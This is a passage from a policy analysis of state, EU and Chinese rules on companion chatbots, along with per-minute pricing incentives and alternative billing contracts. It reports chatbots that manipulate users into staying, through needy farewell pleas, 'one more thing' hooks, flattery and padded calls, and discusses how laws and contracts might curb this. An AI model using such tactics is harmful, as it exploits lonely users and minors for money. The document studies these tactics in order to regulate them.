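These laws seem to cover some of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues studied, but may miss others. Washington and Oregon plainly forbid replies like "Please don't leave, I need you!" with minors, and New York's ban on emotional appeals should cover them as well. The hint at "one more thing" kept people far longer, but it contains no distress or flattery. A Washington court might still object to it, since the statute's list is only illustrative. No provision in Oregon's or New York's law obviously covers it.

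The participants in that experiment were adults, and none of these bans protects users known to be adults. A draft of California's 2025 law, posted on LegiPlex, would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates" among users of any age. The enacted version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), does not include that clause.

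The enacted version does require a break reminder at least every three hours for known minors. Even on Character.AI, average use was only 80 to 120 minutes a day, so the reminder would reach only unusually heavy users. At $1.99 a minute, three hours cost $358.20. Gluck also points out that the law doesn't specify how long a pause must be to restart the three-hour count.

California's SB 1119 deletes even this reminder. The bill gives no date for the deletion, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, as is usual for Californian laws signed the year before. The new time limits start on July 1, so California apparently won't require any break reminders for the six months in between.

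Penalties deter a tactic only if they outweigh what it earns. In the farewell study, the needy plea kept people 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. At $1.99 a minute, those seconds are worth about 82 cents after computing costs. If one use in every 1,200 led to a $1,000 award in Oregon, the plea would lose the seller money. California instead bases penalties on the number of children affected, which protects the heaviest users least. A seller that used the plea on the same child every night for a year would earn about $300, so a $5,000 penalty would deter it only if the chance of paying was above 6 percent.

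Washington's law may provide a better remedy for padded conversations than for emotional distress. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* explains that users can sue for their actual losses and that a court can triple the award up to a limit of $25,000. The state's consumer-protection act covers losses of money or property but not personal injury. A family could put a dollar amount on 200 unwanted minutes more easily than on a child's unhappiness, but it would still have to show that a banned technique caused those minutes.

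### Whether the laws touch the price

None of the four laws limits what a company may charge, requires it to announce a price, or treats per-minute sellers differently from subscription sellers. Washington and California come closest by forbidding chatbots to ask minors for purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship going. A companion could tell a child that the balance is low and give the price, but it could not say, "Buy more minutes so that I can stay with you."

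A time limit also caps a per-minute bill, but at a high amount. At $1.99 a minute, California's limit of two hours a day would allow a bill of $238.80 a day, or $7,164 in a 30-day month. Children who lose money can sue only if the loss exceeds $1,000, which would take more than eight hours of conversation at that price.

When a time limit makes a child stop, a per-minute seller loses revenue, while a subscription seller saves on computing. OpenAI supported the Californian law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It had already ruled out ads for users it believes to be under 18, so a limit on their time probably costs it little.

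### Europe and China

The European Union's rules also protect adults. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot that talks a lonely person into spending thousands of dollars, but it is unlikely to cover one that adds five minutes to a call. The European Commission has pursued addictive design mainly on social media. In February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications broke the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to cover addictive design more generally.

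China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. The draft would require companies to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and would bar them from making dependence a design goal. A service offering emotional companionship would have to stop when the user asked to leave. Parents could limit a child's time and block purchases, which would give them some control over the bill, but companies would still set the price.

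### Objections to the laws

Some critics object that terms such as "excessive praise" are too vague. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) calls for objective, testable requirements based on concrete product features. The criticism has force, because vague terms might lead a cautious company to remove encouragement that helps a child. If a maths tutor responded "Brilliant!" to every correct answer from a nine-year-old, Washington's test would be whether the company designed the praise to create attachment or prolong use, and California's would be whether it was out of proportion. New York's ban on flattery sets no threshold.

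Testable rules have the opposite weakness, because companies can work around them. Anyone can check whether a session ended after an hour, but if a rule banned one phrase, a chatbot could use another. It seems best to combine firm rules for things that software can measure, such as session length, notifications and the response to a goodbye, with a broader standard for deliberate manipulation. Investigators could apply the standard by reading the company's instructions and test results, instead of arguing about individual compliments.

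Vague limits on what a chatbot may express also raise constitutional questions. Gluck notes that Oregon's restrictions may conflict with the First Amendment. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the federal government may challenge the laws on other grounds, since President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

Another objection is that adults should be free to buy as much conversation as they like. These laws largely allow that, but protecting minors requires companies to find out who is an adult. In New York, companies cannot rely on a user's claim to be over 18. They must offer more than one way to check age, including one that either requires no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. California lets companies skip the age check if they give every user the children's protections, so an adult on such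 a service could not lift the two-hour limit until the company knew their age.

Extending the conduct rules to adults would limit their choices less than it might seem, if legislators chose the rules carefully. A rule that makes the chatbot accept a goodbye protects the user's choice to leave, but a ban on warmth or flattery would override what some customers want. Even the goodbye rule would need an exception for role-play the user requested.

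Age checks also cost money, and they take the largest share of revenue from free services. If a check costs 50 cents per user, a seller charging $1.99 a minute earns that back in about 15 seconds of talk. Character.AI took in 44 cents per monthly user in August 2026, so checking every user at that price would have used up more than the month's revenue. An age-check rule could therefore push companion apps towards per-minute pricing, which rewards long conversations the most.

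Companies also have little time to comply with New York's law, which the governor signed on October 28, 65 days before it takes effect. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse remarks on the short turnaround. The state assembly passed the bill unanimously, although its sponsor said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* that it had faced heavy opposition from technology and business groups.

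The Business Council, a New York business group, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026) that an earlier draft of the law would effectively ban minors from useful educational and general-purpose tools. The enacted law exempts customer-service bots and tools that can only discuss one narrow purpose, but covers nearly any other AI that holds a conversation. It also forbids chatbots from implying a "professional relationship" with a minor, which an AI tutor can hardly avoid. Some companies may find it easier to exclude minors, as Character.AI did.

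California exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from its safety audits until 2032. At its August rate, Character.AI would have earned about $64 million a year, so the exemption probably covers most companion apps, including some with millions of users.

### Applying the phone-line remedies to AI

Regulators of premium-rate lines used several remedies that these laws lack. The remedies would be easy to add to a voice chatbot that charges $1.99 a minute, but some would achieve far more than others.

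A spoken price at the start of every call would remind customers with stored card details that they are spending money. But as the Miss Cleo case showed, a per-minute price doesn't help much if the caller doesn't know how many minutes the answer will take. A chatbot company has records of thousands of similar calls, so it could also announce a likely total, for example that most questions like this one take eight minutes and cost about $16. A caller still waiting for an answer after 15 minutes would then have reason to be suspicious. However, a company that padded every call would raise its own average, so the estimate would need to come from an auditor or from several companies' records.

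A running total would show users what they had spent. It could appear on the screen or interrupt a phone call every $10, about every five minutes. People who dislike watching the cost rise would leave sooner, including some who were getting good value. The seller might also learn to promise something interesting just before each announcement.

A spending cap changes the seller's incentive as well as informing users about their spending. Under Sprint's former $15 limit, the seller would earn nothing more after seven and a half minutes. If users could lift the cap by saying "yes", the seller would have a reason to make the chatbot ask in the middle of a story. A cap that users set in advance, with any increase taking effect no sooner than the next day, would better protect them from impulsive spending.

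Automatic disconnection after 30 minutes, as in Austria, would limit a call to $59.70, but it would also cut off a learner in the middle of a lesson or a caller in crisis. Ending the charge after 30 minutes and letting the call continue would avoid this. The seller would then lose ten cents a minute, so it would want to end the call. The law would have to require it to stay on the line with a caller in danger until someone else could take over.

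The most promising addition is to stop charging once the user says goodbye and to resume only if the user explicitly agrees. The 82 extra seconds that the "one more thing" message gained in the farewell study would then cost a per-minute seller 14 cents instead of earning it $2.58 after computing costs. Users might say goodbye early to get free conversation, but the company could prevent that by ending the call a minute after the goodbye. The seller could still try to delay the goodbye, and users who leave without saying it would not benefit.

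### Whether pay-per-call law already applies

In the United States, the 900-Number Rule could apply to an AI, because the federal definition of a pay-per-call service depends on the number and the charge and doesn't require a human to answer. An AI psychic on a 900 number would have to give the free preamble. Under federal law, a service that charges a caller's card for information during a toll-free call, without an earlier agreement, must also first announce the price per minute and let the caller hang up free of charge.

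But AI services have little reason to use either kind of number. CarynAI ran on Telegram, and Just Like Me sells its video calls directly. Their users have agreed to terms and given their card details, much like the customers whose prior agreements exempted sellers in the 1990s. British premium-rate law likewise covers only charges made through the customer's phone account, so it doesn't cover an app that charges a card.

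General consumer law still forbids lying about the price or hiding a charge. It is much less clear whether the law forbids a chatbot from talking slowly when the price is honestly stated. Congress or a state could fill the gap by defining the service by how it charges, for instance as any conversation with software that a consumer pays for by time. The definition would also have to cover payment in virtual coins and credits, or sellers would switch to those.

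### Five contracts for one call

A company can weaken the incentive without a new law by changing what it charges for. In this example, answering a caller's question properly takes 10 minutes, the seller can stretch the call to 15, and each minute costs the seller 10 cents. The table leaves out any effect on future business.

| Contract | Extra profit from stretching the call | New distortion |
|---|---|---|
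| $1.99 a minute (for comparison) | $9.45 | – |
| $19.90 a session | −$0.50 | Splitting one problem into two sessions |
| $1.99 a minute for ten minutes, then ten cents | $0 | Stretching short calls to ten minutes |
| $1.99 a minute, at most $40 a month | $9.45 well below the cap, −$0.50 once the caller has reached it | Bringing light users up to the cap |
| $1.99 a minute, with a refund if the problem is unresolved | $8.46 if one caller in ten claims a refund | Persuading callers that the problem is solved |
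| $5 a session, plus $15 if the user later rates it worthwhile | −$0.50, unless ratings improve | Flattering the user |

The session fee removes the incentive to pad conversations but rewards incomplete answers. One ten-minute session earns the seller $18.90, while two five-minute sessions earn $38.80. Free follow-up calls for a week would remove most of that gain. The seller would then prefer customers with quick questions, though it would still make $13.90 on a learner who needed an hour.

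The falling price works well for calls that need at least ten minutes and badly for shorter ones. Stretching a four-minute question to ten minutes earns the seller $11.34, more than it could gain from the longer question under the ordinary tariff. Moving the threshold earlier leaves less room for padding, but the seller must then charge more at the beginning to earn the same profit. At the limit, the seller charges $18.90 to open the call plus ten cents a minute. A ten-minute call still costs $19.90, and the seller makes the same profit on a call of any length. Dulleck and Kerschbamer recommend such equal profits in their work on credence goods. But somebody with a 30-second question would pay almost $19, and the seller would have a strong reason to make customers call twice.

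A monthly cap helps the heaviest users most. Someone who talked to CarynAI for two hours a day would have paid $40 a month instead of $3,600. A cap gives little protection to a customer who needs only 12 minutes a month, because the seller can still earn another $15.31 by stretching those calls up to the cap. After the cap, the seller wants the customer to leave and may offer a slower or weaker model, while the customer no longer has the per-minute charge as a reason to stop.

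Refunds address a different problem, paying for a call that achieved nothing. They give the seller a reason to continue when another five minutes would solve the caller's problem, but they do little to discourage padding once the answer is ready. If 10 percent of callers would claim a refund after ten minutes, stretching the call to 15 minutes is still more profitable unless it raises that share above 38 percent. Refunds also invite false claims, and the seller may respond by refusing service to people who claim often, some of whom simply have hard problems.

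Pay tied to later ratings comes closest to paying for what users endorse on reflection. Five extra minutes are profitable only if they raise the chance of a good rating by more than 3.3 percentage points. But a seller may get better ratings by agreeing with the user, and a user who can save $15 by giving a bad rating has a reason to give one. The contract therefore suits cases where an employer or insurer pays and the user has nothing to gain from the rating. Even then, most users may not leave a rating. Customers rated only 17 percent of chats in the Alibaba experiment, and the contract would have to specify what the seller earns from unrated chats.

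For practical advice, a session fee with free follow-up calls looks like the best of the five options, because customers can notice an unfinished answer more easily than a padded one. For companionship, which has no answer to finish, a monthly cap and a free goodbye would limit the largest bills and the most obvious form of stalling.

Sellers may not offer such terms. A business that buys thousands of calls can negotiate them, but a consumer has to accept the listed rate. An honest seller might still choose a cap or a session fee to attract customers who distrust per-minute billing, particularly if running a voice chatbot costs it only a few cents a minute. The companies that gain most from long calls have the least reason to do the same, so a law or an app store's rules would probably have to require them to.
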